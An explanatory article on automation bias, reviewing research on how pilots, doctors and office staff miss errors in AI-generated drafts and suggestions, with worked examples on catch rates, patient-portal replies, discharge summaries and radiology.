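# Automation bias in AI-assisted writing: why people miss flawed and discriminatory drafts

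## Automation bias and what it means to check a draft

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, and to discount signs that the output is wrong. Much of the early research concerned pilots, who sometimes followed a faulty cockpit computer even though the instruments in front of them showed the correct reading. The same tendency now matters in ordinary office work, because many people spend part of the day approving text that a machine wrote. A doctor might be given a drafted reply to a patient, a recruiter might be given a summary of a candidate, and a student might be given a first paragraph. They can all edit the text, but they may not notice what needs changing.

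An AI drafting tool uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to instructions. The software gives the model an instruction, such as "answer this email", along with source material, which may include the email itself, earlier letters and notes. The model then builds the answer one small piece at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. This process does not guarantee that a date in the answer matches the date in the file, or that the source material included the right file. The result is an AI draft, a text for a person to review, edit and send or sign as their own.

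Someone who writes a letter from scratch has to look up the date before typing it, but someone who reviews a draft can approve the date already there without checking it. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer, and warns that this arrangement depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. The agency also points out that people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it, so a doctor who leaves the notes to software may remember less about the patient. If that is right, the doctor will also know less when reviewing the next draft than if they had written the earlier notes themselves.

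### From the cockpit to the clinic

By the 1990s, aircraft and power plants had enough automation for researchers to catalogue the ways people mishandle it. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named three of them. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the human operator with a role that is a by-product of the machine. A reviewing job that exists only because nobody quite trusts the software on its own comes close to abuse in this sense.

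In an early experiment in 1992, Mosier and colleagues put pilots in a simulated engine fire with an automated checklist that wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots, 75% complied, while only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist, according to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026).

People under pressure may miss things whether or not a machine is helping them. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes a test of that possibility. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that displayed a prompt when one of these 100 events occurred, and half had only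 the instruments. The researchers programmed the aid to show nothing at six events and to give a wrong instruction at six others. They told the students that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were always right.

In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students who had it followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. On average, these students underestimated the aid's reliability, rating it at about 81% when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain their errors very well. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. But across all 100 events the aided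 students did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, and this gain belongs beside the misses in any citation of the experiment.

In a follow-up with 144 students, neither adding a second crew member to help with monitoring nor giving a standing order to verify every instruction reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about these errors cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not improve their responses to unprompted events. The participants were undergraduates at a desktop computer, but the result should still worry any office that relies on a second signature as its safeguard.

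Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, studied the effect in medicine. A systematic review for the project found few studies designed to measure automation bias, so Goddard gave 26 British general practitioners 20 simulated prescribing cases each. For each case, the doctor chose a prescription, then saw computer advice that was right 70% of the time and could switch. Doctors corrected a wrong answer in 13.1% of cases and abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 5.2%, so accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. The 5.2% figure is an unusually clean measure of automation bias, but Goddard could obtain it only because each doctor had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a person who opens an AI draft has often not formed one.

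The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, has since applied the idea to general-purpose AI and lists automation bias among the risks to human autonomy. It cites evidence from medical diagnosis and everyday writing with chatbots, and notes that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Older accounts blamed divided attention, as when a pilot has too much to watch. Reading through a letter is a single task, but Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias in single tasks too, such as interpreting a heart trace with computer assistance.

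### Bias, complacency and overreliance

Writers on the subject often conflate three terms. One is automation complacency, which is reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right. A clerk who reads the first fifty drafts closely, finds no errors and skims the fifty-first has become complacent, even if the fifty-first is perfect. According to AHRQ, the less often a system errs, the less vigilant its users may become, and the more likely they are to miss the few errors that do occur.

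Overreliance, the behaviour that experiments measure, is accepting an AI output that is wrong. It can have causes other than bias. The reviewer may not know the subject, may have only forty seconds per draft, or may have no file to compare the draft with. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if evidence against the machine was available. By their definition, a pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction shows the bias if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if nothing does. They also exclude errors that come from an unreasonable workload. Any judgement of someone who reviews drafts therefore has to consider the time and effort it takes to establish whether a statement is true.

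Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak form, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which they look at it and follow the machine anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with misplaced deference. The difference matters considerably in practice, because putting the file next to the draft might help a reviewer who never opened the file but does little for one who read it and still believed the draft.

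Researchers still disagree about why people do this. Skitka and colleagues attributed it to people saving mental effort, since following the machine is easier than searching for information and weighing it. Parasuraman and Manzey, in a 2010 synthesis, traced both complacency and automation bias to excessive trust in the system. The flight-task students fit the effort explanation better, because they underrated their aid and still followed it. Parasuraman and Manzey also observed that the bias grows when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the analysis, and a finished letter that needs only a signature is a very specific recommendation. The letter's tone and layout may also affect how people check it.

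People do not always defer to automated advice. Some reject good advice after seeing a system fail once or twice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The same office can easily have both kinds of reviewer.

### Errors of commission, errors of omission and missing content

Suppose that a tenant emails her housing association. Her heating has failed, and she has a three-week-old baby. The association's calendar shows an engineer's visit on Thursday 12 March, and its rules entitle any household with an infant to borrow an electric heater. A drafting tool produces this reply (the letter and the association are invented):

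> Dear Ms Hale,
>
> Thank you for letting us know about your heating. An engineer will visit on Tuesday 10 March between 8 am and noon. Please make sure an adult is at home.

A housing officer reads the draft, finds it polite and clear, and sends it. Accepting the wrong date is an error of commission, in which the reviewer lets through something wrong that the system supplied. The officer also orders no heater, because the draft contained no reminder to do so. That is an error of omission, a failure to act when the system gives no prompt, as in the case of the gauge that went red while the aid showed nothing.

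The letter also should have offered the heater and did not. This is missing content, a fault in the draft that is easy to confuse with the officer's omission. If the officer had remembered the rule, ordered a heater and added a line about it, the draft would still have had missing content, but the officer would have made no error. Conversely, if Ms Hale had mentioned a smell of gas, the officer should have telephoned, and no improvement to the letter would have replaced the call.

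The faults also call for different kinds of checking. The officer can find the wrong date by comparing a line of the draft with the calendar. But no sentence in the draft looks suspicious because of the missing offer, so to find it the officer has to go back to the email, notice the mention of the baby, remember the rule and see that the draft contains nothing about it.

### The catch rate

The catch rate is the share of flawed drafts that reviewers correct before approval. If 50 drafts are flawed and reviewers correct 20, the catch rate is 40%. Researchers sometimes count flaws instead of drafts, which can give a different figure for the same work. For example, a reviewer who fixes one of the two flaws in Ms Hale's letter has caught half the flaws but still sends a flawed letter.

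Computing the rate requires knowing how many drafts were flawed, including those that nobody noticed. Offices seldom know this. Experimenters get around the problem by planting errors in the material themselves, as they have done with drafted replies to patients. Offices tend to have a record of edits instead, but a reviewer who changes a lot is not necessarily careful.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, show why that fails. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, so they knew which were wrong and could separate the wrong figures that people accepted from the right figures that people "corrected". For one table, the figure was right, but seeing this took some knowledge of how companies account for purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants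 judged it correctly. The rest marked it as wrong, and a log of edits would have made them look diligent.

In the same experiment, half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and the other half only had to mark it. The extra work led people to make fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through, which Bengio and colleagues cite as an example of automation bias. But people with the extra work also left more right figures alone. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the gap disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences among the participants. Someone who looked only at the number of edits would have concluded that the group with extra work had checked less carefully. Time spent on an item was no better a guide to whether it had been judged correctly, since participants averaged 55 seconds both on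 items they got right and on items they got wrong.

A single catch rate can also hide large differences between types of error. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a slip such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. When they had to understand the rules for the task to recognise the error, they caught 31%. An office whose drafts contain mostly typing slips will therefore report a high catch rate, even if its reviewers miss most of the errors that require understanding the rules.

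Nor does the catch rate measure how many errors reach the reader. That number depends on the tool as well:

flawed drafts sent = number of drafts × share flawed × (1 − catch rate)

A better drafting tool can reduce the number of flawed letters sent even if reviewers become much worse at catching flaws. In a hypothetical office that sends tenants 1,000 letters a month, 5% of drafts, or 50, are flawed. Reviewers catch a third of these, so about 33 flawed letters go out. The office then buys a better tool, and only 1% of drafts, or 10, are flawed. Reviewers now see a flaw once in a hundred letters, so they grow complacent and catch only a tenth of the flawed drafts. Nine flawed letters go out, nearly three-quarters fewer than before.

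If nobody had read the new tool's drafts, 10 flawed letters would have gone out instead of nine, so reviewers now prevent one bad letter a month. Whether that is worth their time depends on what the letter would have contained. This calculation counts all flaws equally, but the flaws that remain in a better tool's drafts may well be the kind that participants in the emissions experiment caught only 31% of the time. It also leaves out any correct drafts into which reviewers introduce errors.

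### The comparison with unaided writing

Whether nine flawed letters in a thousand is a good result depends on how many the staff would have produced without the tool. Suppose, in this invented case, that they make a mistake in 20 of every 1,000 letters they write themselves. Then the old tool, with 33 flawed letters sent, was worse than no tool, and the new one, with nine, is better. This comparison requires the error rate for unaided work as well as the tool's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate.

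In both Skitka's flight task and Goddard's prescribing study, people with the fallible aid did better overall than people without it, but this does not always happen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of doctors working with AI and concluded that researchers should measure assisted and unassisted performance directly, because an accurate system does not necessarily make its user equally accurate. In one randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez discusses, GPT-4, now an old language model, scored 92% when it worked alone. Doctors with access to it scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

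Even a fair count of errors can miss whether they follow a pattern. Beck and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that people's mistakes tend to be random when they label data by hand, whereas the mistakes that remain after they review machine suggestions are more systematic. Twenty careless letters written by housing office staff would probably be spread across its tenants, but nine flawed letters from a drafting tool could all contain the same mistake and go to the same kind of tenant.

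## Doctors replying to patients: planted errors in message drafts

A patient portal is a secure website, linked to the medical record, where patients can see test results and message their doctor. Olsen (2026) reported in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that patients wrote 153% more of these messages in 2025 than in 2020. Primary care doctors get almost 50 a day, according to Biro and Ratwani in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. Epic, a company whose record software many hospitals use, now offers a tool that drafts replies. The doctor sees the draft beside the patient's message and can edit the draft or start with a blank reply.

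### Four flawed drafts among eighteen

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (April 2025), Biro, Ratwani and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington. Each doctor received 18 messages from fictitious patients with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies as they saw fit before "sending" them. The researchers had planted a serious error in four of the drafts.

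One draft misspelled the name of a medicine. Another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third understated the urgency of a patient's signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about a stomach virus in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Ketoacidosis can be fatal, but it often begins with vomiting and stomach pain.

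Doctors have to check for these errors in different ways. Anyone who knows the drug can see the misspelling in the draft. The vaccination advice looks fine unless the doctor knows that the guidance has changed or looks it up. For the clot and the ketoacidosis, the doctor has to work out from the patient's message what might be wrong and then notice that the draft doesn't match. The ketoacidosis draft also lacks a necessary line telling the family to get urgent care, so a doctor who sent it unchanged and did nothing else made an error of omission as well.

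For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix it, according to a summary by epocrates, a clinical reference service. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average doctor missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. Only five doctors caught the ketoacidosis error. One doctor caught all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one uncorrected.

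Surprisingly, the doctors caught the misspelling no more often than the other errors. At most seven of the 20 corrected the drug name, whereas participants in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment caught 82% of simple slips. Those participants had a table to compare each figure with, and perhaps people find slips more easily when comparing two things than when reading a fluent paragraph. But this is one misspelling and 20 doctors, so the difference may not replicate.

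Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent each flawed draft unchanged, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Since 13 to 15 doctors missed each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 80% that they reduced mental workload. Three-quarters agreed that they were safe to use, and as many found them empathetic. Agreement was lowest on accuracy, at 70%. At least 14 of the 15 doctors who considered the drafts safe had just sent a patient a message containing an error.

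These ratings are more reasonable than they look, because a doctor who misses an error thinks she has read another sound draft. The average participant caught about 1.3 of the four errors, so only about 7% of the drafts would have seemed flawed to her, when 22% were. In ordinary practice, doctors might keep this impression for a long time. If the child ends up in an emergency department, for example, nobody may trace the delay back to a line about stomach viruses.

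### Competing explanations for the misses

Biro and Ratwani offer several explanations from earlier research. One is automation complacency, and another is automation bias, which they consider more common among overworked people looking for relief. A third is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information to fit existing beliefs. A doctor who suspects a stomach bug may be less critical of a draft that agrees. They also use the term functional fixedness to mean that a ready-made answer makes it harder to think of less likely alternatives. A doctor who might have considered diabetes after reading only the patient's message may not consider it with "stomach virus" already on the screen.

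All of these are plausible, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. To detect confirmation bias, the researchers would have needed to know what each doctor thought before seeing the draft, as Goddard did in the prescribing study. To detect functional fixedness, they would have needed a second group of doctors who read the same messages without drafts. If 15 out of 20 of those doctors had also overlooked the ketoacidosis, the draft would have done no harm, and the problem would be the difficulty of spotting a rare emergency in a short message. There was no such group, so although the experiment measures overreliance, it cannot show how many of the errors the drafts caused.

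Doctors may have missed the vaccination error for reasons unrelated to bias. A doctor who had not heard about the new guidance would have approved the old advice from any source. Jovchevski and colleagues' definition requires contrary evidence, such as the signs of ketoacidosis in the message, but it is much less clear that the doctors had any evidence against the vaccination advice.

The experiment also can't settle whether omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements. Biro and Ratwani think they can be, and describe a second experiment in which software generated 44 draft notes from 11 scripted consultations. The notes contained 127 errors, most often omissions of something the doctor and patient had discussed. In the message experiment, though, the doctors missed the four errors about equally often. The difference between 13 and 15 misses among 20 people could easily be due to chance.

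The small sample limits every other figure too. If five doctors out of 20 catch an error, the true share among similar doctors could plausibly be from 9% to 49%. Even at 49%, about half of the flawed drafts would go uncorrected. The doctors in the study also all worked in one region, and because the patients were fictitious, no doctor could remember an earlier visit or worry about what would happen to the child.

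### Attention when most drafts are sound

Biro and colleagues emphasize complacency. They suggest that the doctors' vigilance may have declined as they worked because most of the drafts were free of errors. This explanation combines two ideas that make different predictions. If people tire of keeping watch, they will miss more errors late in a session, whatever the quality of the drafts, whereas people responding to reliability will miss more when errors are rare, even at the start of the day.

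Separating the two would take a larger experiment. Researchers could give some doctors one flawed draft in 18 and others nine, and within each group show the same flawed draft early to half the doctors and late to the other half. In this study, every doctor had four flawed drafts among 18, and with so few doctors and errors, even a comparison of early and late drafts would be too noisy to settle much. The suggestion is reasonable but unproven. Researchers in a mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes had the same expectation, so they made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility.

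Attention might also decline when flawed drafts are rare, because each error takes longer to find. Suppose that checking a draft properly takes one minute and always reveals any error. With four flawed drafts in 18, a doctor finds an error every four and a half minutes on average. With one in 100, it takes 100 minutes. A doctor with 50 messages a day would then meet a flawed draft every other day, and would have to read all the others just as carefully to find it. A doctor who stops checking carefully may be making a sensible decision for most messages, but it is a terrible one for the child with ketoacidosis.

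The error rate of real drafts is hard to estimate. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, had a physician read 100 drafts that Stanford's system had produced for real messages in late 2024 and early 2025. The physician found at least one error in 57 of them, mostly errors of clinical reasoning. But the team had chosen half the sample from drafts that an automated checker had flagged, so the overall rate is probably lower. They also defined errors broadly, including departures from a clinic's usual procedures.

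Dangerous drafts are rarer. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. GPT-4 is an older model, and if newer models make fewer such errors, each remaining error will take longer to find.

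### What clinicians do with drafts at work

In the simulation, the doctors' task was to review and edit every draft. At work, doctors can ignore the drafts, and they usually do. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that New York University researchers followed more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. When the software showed a draft, clinicians started from it 19.4% of the time. In a five-week pilot at Stanford in 2023, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts available to them. Hu and colleagues found no average above about 20% in the early pilots they reviewed.

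The drafts have not saved much time either. At New York University, the median reply took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, but the time clinicians spent reviewing or ignoring other drafts often cancelled out the difference. Reply times at Stanford did not change, although clinicians reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. More recently, *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) described faster replies but no drop in after-hours work.

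"Used" in these figures usually means that the clinician clicked a button to start from the draft, even if little of it remained in the final message. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) compared drafts with the messages that doctors sent at a large Dutch hospital. Doctors started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, a much higher rate than in the earlier figures, but in more than half of those cases the draft and the final message shared less than a tenth of their words by the researchers' measure. Only about a quarter of all replies drew substantially on a draft. In one example, the draft told a patient that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised sending a sample after that. The doctor's reply advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

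Hu and colleagues also report a pilot in which only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. In Biro's simulation, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unedited. The two figures measure different things, since the pilot included drafts that clinicians chose not to use. Applying the simulation's result to every draft a hospital generates would greatly overstate the number of errors reaching patients.

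A Dartmouth study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain why clinicians leave so many drafts alone. The team started with 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural health system. Clinicians wrote the replies in this archive, and the health system did not allow the researchers' models to answer real patients, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the impression that a live AI tool had written replies in the portal. The team trained models on most of the exchanges, then had various models draft replies to 700 messages across three test sets and compared the drafts with the clinicians' replies.

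Their method splits the clinician's reply into sentences and looks for matching content in the draft. Two proportions follow from this. Recall is the share of the clinician's content that the draft already contains, and precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. The researchers combine them into a single score:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score estimates how much editing a draft saves, assuming that adding a sentence takes as much effort as deleting one. The best commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain. Its drafts covered 43% of what the clinician wanted to say (recall), and only 20% of their content was needed (precision). Its average score was 0.26, an estimated saving of about a quarter of the editing.

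Clinicians' own replies did only a little better by the same measure. Seegmiller and colleagues had three clinicians answer each of 40 messages, then treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. Starting from a colleague's reply would have saved 24% of the editing. Doctors evidently answer the same patient so differently that a colleague's good reply would need nearly as much rewriting as the software's, so a doctor who discards a draft may have found nothing wrong with it.

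The drafts did differ from the clinicians' replies in a way that matters for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Much like the ketoacidosis draft, the AI draft gave a common explanation instead of asking a question that might have revealed a less obvious one. Here, though, the physician did not base the reply on the draft.

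### Whether low uptake is a form of scrutiny

If clinicians leave four drafts in five unused, most flawed drafts never reach a patient. Whether this also shows that doctors at work are far more careful than the 20 in the simulation depends on why they reject drafts.

Suppose clinicians see 1,000 drafts, 100 of them flawed, and use 200. If they choose by tone and length, about 20 of the drafts they use will be flawed, the same proportion as in the full set. If they choose by accuracy, only two might be flawed. Uptake is 20% in both cases, so readers can't tell from uptake alone whether clinicians checked the drafts for errors.

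The evidence on why clinicians use or reject drafts points mostly to style and convenience. At New York University, clinicians were more likely to use drafts that were shorter, easier to read and more informative. Physicians preferred a neutral tone and support staff a warmer one. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated Epic's drafts below those of two systems that a hospital ran itself, but the gap was largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. Completeness also affects safety, as the ketoacidosis case shows, but a doctor may reject a draft for being long-winded without considering whether it is true.

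Many rejections in the Dutch data seem to have been quick. Doctors who began with a blank reply did so a median of 34 seconds after last opening the message, compared with 53 seconds for those who kept a substantial part of the draft. That is long enough to read a short message and decide to answer it in the usual way, but it leaves little time to check a draft against the record. Uptake also varied between departments. Orthopaedic doctors started from the draft in all 27 of their replies, while oncologists did so in 21% of their 70. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues point to differences in the questions patients ask, in working routines and in how well the tool's generic instructions suited each specialty. Greater vigilance among oncologists seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

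Editing is a better sign of scrutiny than a click, but for each flawed draft in the simulation, four to eight doctors made edits and still sent the error. Much of the editing at work concerns practical arrangements. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarises research by Poursoltan and colleagues, in which edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent, while edits to clinical interpretations took the most time per message. A clinician can therefore spend a lot of time editing drafts without questioning the diagnoses in them.

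A draft may also influence a doctor who reads it but doesn't use it. If she sees "stomach virus", dislikes the wording and writes her own kinder message about a stomach virus, the software will record the draft as unused. Functional fixedness predicts this kind of influence, but counting clicks and matching words cannot detect it.

Stanford's archive could answer part of the question, because it holds the patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's reply for each exchange. Researchers could take the drafts that a physician had marked as wrong and count how many of the errors remained in the final replies, including replies that the clinician had started from scratch. This would show how often clinicians catch errors in real work. Chen and colleagues were testing an automated checker, and their physician assessed only the drafts.

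Any protection from low uptake will probably shrink as the tools improve. Uptake at New York University rose modestly as the hospital refined its instructions to the model. In another pilot in Hu and colleagues' review, it rose from 17.5% to 35.8% at follow-up, after nurses had joined the physicians. Better drafts contain fewer errors, which may matter most. But a clinician who bases most of her replies on drafts is in much the same position as the doctors in Biro's simulation, except that she will have seen far more than 14 sound drafts before the next flawed one.

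## Discharge papers and mammograms: which errors experienced doctors catch

Doctors can ignore a drafted reply to a message, but nearly every patient who leaves hospital needs a discharge summary. It records, for the patient and the next doctor, what was wrong, what the hospital did and what should happen next. Doctors must gather these details from several parts of the record, usually in a hurry, so hospitals have good reason to let software write the first draft. The doctor who reviews that draft has normally just treated the patient, an advantage that the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation lacked because their patients were fictitious.

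### Invented sentences and misread abbreviations

Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a trial of AI drafting in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to two groups. Doctors prepared one group's discharge papers from standard templates. For the other group, a language model on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a doctor then reviewed. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

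Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing, but they caught some errors far more often than others. They removed 18 of the 22 additions that nothing in the child's record supported, but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded into the wrong words. The other 16 wrong expansions went into the final papers.

These are catch rates of 82% and 27%. With so few errors, the true rates could plausibly range from 60% to 95% for the additions and from 11% to 50% for the abbreviations. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The model made the errors itself, in papers for real children, so the trial is a better guide to everyday work than a simulation with planted errors. But the totals are less certain, because they leave out any error that both the doctors and the researchers missed.

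In an invented example, a doctor examines a boy with stomach ache and types "BS normal" in her notes, meaning that his bowel sounds were normal. In the AI draft, this becomes "breath sounds normal", and there is also a Monday appointment with a dietitian that nobody arranged. The doctor will probably notice the appointment, because she doesn't remember it and it isn't in her notes. She is less likely to notice the error about breath sounds, because her notes do describe something as normal, she probably listened to the boy's chest as well, and his lungs probably sounded fine. To catch it, she has to remember what she meant by "BS", which no longer appears in the draft, or check her notes.

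So a doctor can catch an unsupported addition by asking where it came from, but a wrong expansion seems to have a source. If she never reopens the notes, she shows what Jovchevski and colleagues call the weak form of automation bias.

That explanation fits the numbers, but the trial did not test it, and there are others. Doctors may have noticed some wrong expansions and left them alone as harmless. Reviewers judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records to be seriously consequential, and a busy doctor might reasonably let "breath sounds" stand. Deleting a sentence is also quicker than working out the right words. In *Editing with AI* (2025), researchers counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and nine rewordings among doctors' changes to drafted answers for patients. But those deletions removed redundant details, so they are better evidence that doctors prefer short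 answers than that they can spot falsehoods.

Finding no serious discrepancies in 58 AI-assisted records is only partly reassuring, because the true rate could still be about 5%, which would be alarming in a busy department. The trial's main outcome, how well families' understanding of the visit matched the record, hardly differed between the groups (a difference of −0.01, with a plausible range from −0.12 to 0.10). The wrong expansions therefore don't seem to have confused many parents, but they might mislead a doctor who relies on the record later.

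Stanford's patient messages show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues ran their automated checker over 1,570 drafts and found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used, compared with 0.69 among those they discarded. This is some evidence that clinicians avoid drafts with errors as well as badly written ones. The drafts they used were less likely to greet the patient by the wrong name, include another patient's data or leave part of the question unanswered. But failures to direct the patient to more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common in the used drafts, and incorrect clinical guidance was 0.9 points more common. Among 132 drafts, one percentage point is one or two messages, so these increases may be noise. Still, there was no sign that clinicians avoided these subtler errors as they did the obvious ones.

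A third example comes from the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), junior doctors edited both AI-written and physician-written versions under time pressure. The AI versions were 25% longer, yet the doctors made over 20% fewer edits to them. Senior doctors then rated the edited versions equal in overall quality. They found the edited AI drafts more complete, but also more prone to confabulations, meaning statements that the record did not support. The difference was about one point on a ten-point scale, and most of the confabulations were minor. The senior doctors attributed many of them to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order. A misplaced event may be hard to catch for the same reason as a wrong expansion. If a draft puts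 a fever and an operation in the wrong order, a doctor who checks the record for each will still find both.

### How far experience protects

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, audited 50 AI drafts at a hospital in Seoul and found one fabrication, in a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Six emergency doctors edited this draft. Five removed the false procedures, and the least experienced doctor left them in.

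This result rests on a single error. The doctors had also written their own notes on the same patient in a session that ended only an hour earlier, so they had unusually good reason to know there was no splint.

Radiology offers a better test of experience, because researchers can give beginners and veterans the same images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale on which low numbers mean benign and high numbers mean probable cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system that did not in fact exist. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

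According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, when the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience helped a lot in those cases, but the very experienced radiologists still chose the wrong category more than half the time.

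These figures compare two different sets of mammograms, and the radiologists had suggestions for both. The right suggestions presumably raised the higher figures, and the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, so the harm from a wrong suggestion is probably smaller than the 60-point gap among the inexperienced readers. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that the radiologists' mistakes affected no patients.

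A BI-RADS category also differs from a draft because it is one judgement with no supporting text, and the radiologist can compare it with an image she has to read anyway. A discharge summary contains dozens of statements from different parts of a record. Some may look odd enough to make a reader suspicious of the rest, but she also has far more to check. The mammography figures show that experts can defer to a machine within their own specialty, but they can't be used to estimate how many errors the same people would miss in a page of prose.

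*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes a comparison that the mammography experiment lacks, because its nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature, such as the small funnel where a vessel normally branches off, as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings and in seven with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers gave 19 unremarkable ratings both times.

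The veterans' apparent immunity is based on only a few people, and they did not read the scans perfectly. Even without AI, they found something suspicious in 11 of the 30 readings, as often as the beginners did. In this study, experience made a visible difference only when the software was wrong. The mammography results show the same pattern, with the three groups within three points of one another when the suggestions were right.

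This makes the protection that experience gives hard to notice. If only one suggestion in 100 were wrong, and Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists otherwise behaved as they did in the experiment, the least experienced group would be right 79.1% of the time and the most experienced 81.9%. The most experienced would still be right more than twice as often on the mammograms that the AI got wrong, but a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that beginners could review the AI's work almost as well.

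Confidence may be part of the explanation. The inexperienced radiologists were less sure of their own ratings, so it was understandable that they deferred to a machine that had just been right ten times in a row. An experienced reader has also seen many harmless features that look like disease, and may recognise the mistake the software has made. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so some apparent automation bias may be a general difficulty in rejecting advice.

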